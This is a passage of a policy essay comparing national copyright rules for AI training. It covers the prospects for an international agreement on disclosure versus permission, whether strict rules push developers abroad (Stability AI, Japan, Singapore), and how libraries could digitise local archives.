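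A new agreement would need the support of governments that benefit from the current differences between countries' rules. The United States, which argues in court that training is fair use, would have little reason to sign one that required licences. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Jensen wants member states to ratify, does not regulate intellectual property. Its explanatory report mentions only that transparency could help copyright holders enforce their rights. An agreement on disclosure therefore looks easier to reach than one on permission, since a company could meet several countries' requirements by publishing one summary.

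### Whether strict countries lose developers

Biga argues that countries with restrictive rules give up their chance to develop AI that understands their language and culture. In its 2024 consultation, the British government claimed that unclear law was leading developers to train their models abroad, and that this put smaller British firms that could not do so at a disadvantage.

Stability AI's history supports only part of this. The company trained on computers abroad but kept its headquarters in London. Renting foreign servers is also fairly easy for a small company, though it would still have to keep its staff from making copies in Britain, which means legal advice and awkward working arrangements. The burden on developers is real but may be modest, and British authors gain little from the strict law because it does not stop anyone from training on their books abroad.

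Permissive rules have not been enough to attract the leading developers. Japan has allowed training since 2019 and Singapore since 2021, yet the strongest models come from American companies, despite the copyright lawsuits they face. Investment, chips and skilled researchers evidently matter more. It is unclear whether this would hold if American courts ruled clearly against the companies, because the companies have so far been able to expect fair use to protect most of their training.

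Better evidence comes from academic data mining before generative AI. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé found that it made up a smaller share of published research in countries where researchers needed the copyright owner's consent. Academics are less able than companies to move their work abroad, and other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. Still, the finding suggests that strict rules mostly restrain people who can't easily work elsewhere.

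The same applies to material that exists in only one place. A developer can copy a Polish news website from anywhere, but somebody in Poland has to scan a newspaper archive that survives only on paper. Biga's concern about local knowledge is most convincing here. A country could address it by letting libraries and research institutes digitise such archives for analysis, as the EU's research exception does, while still requiring companies that sell chatbots to respect a rights holder's refusal or pay.
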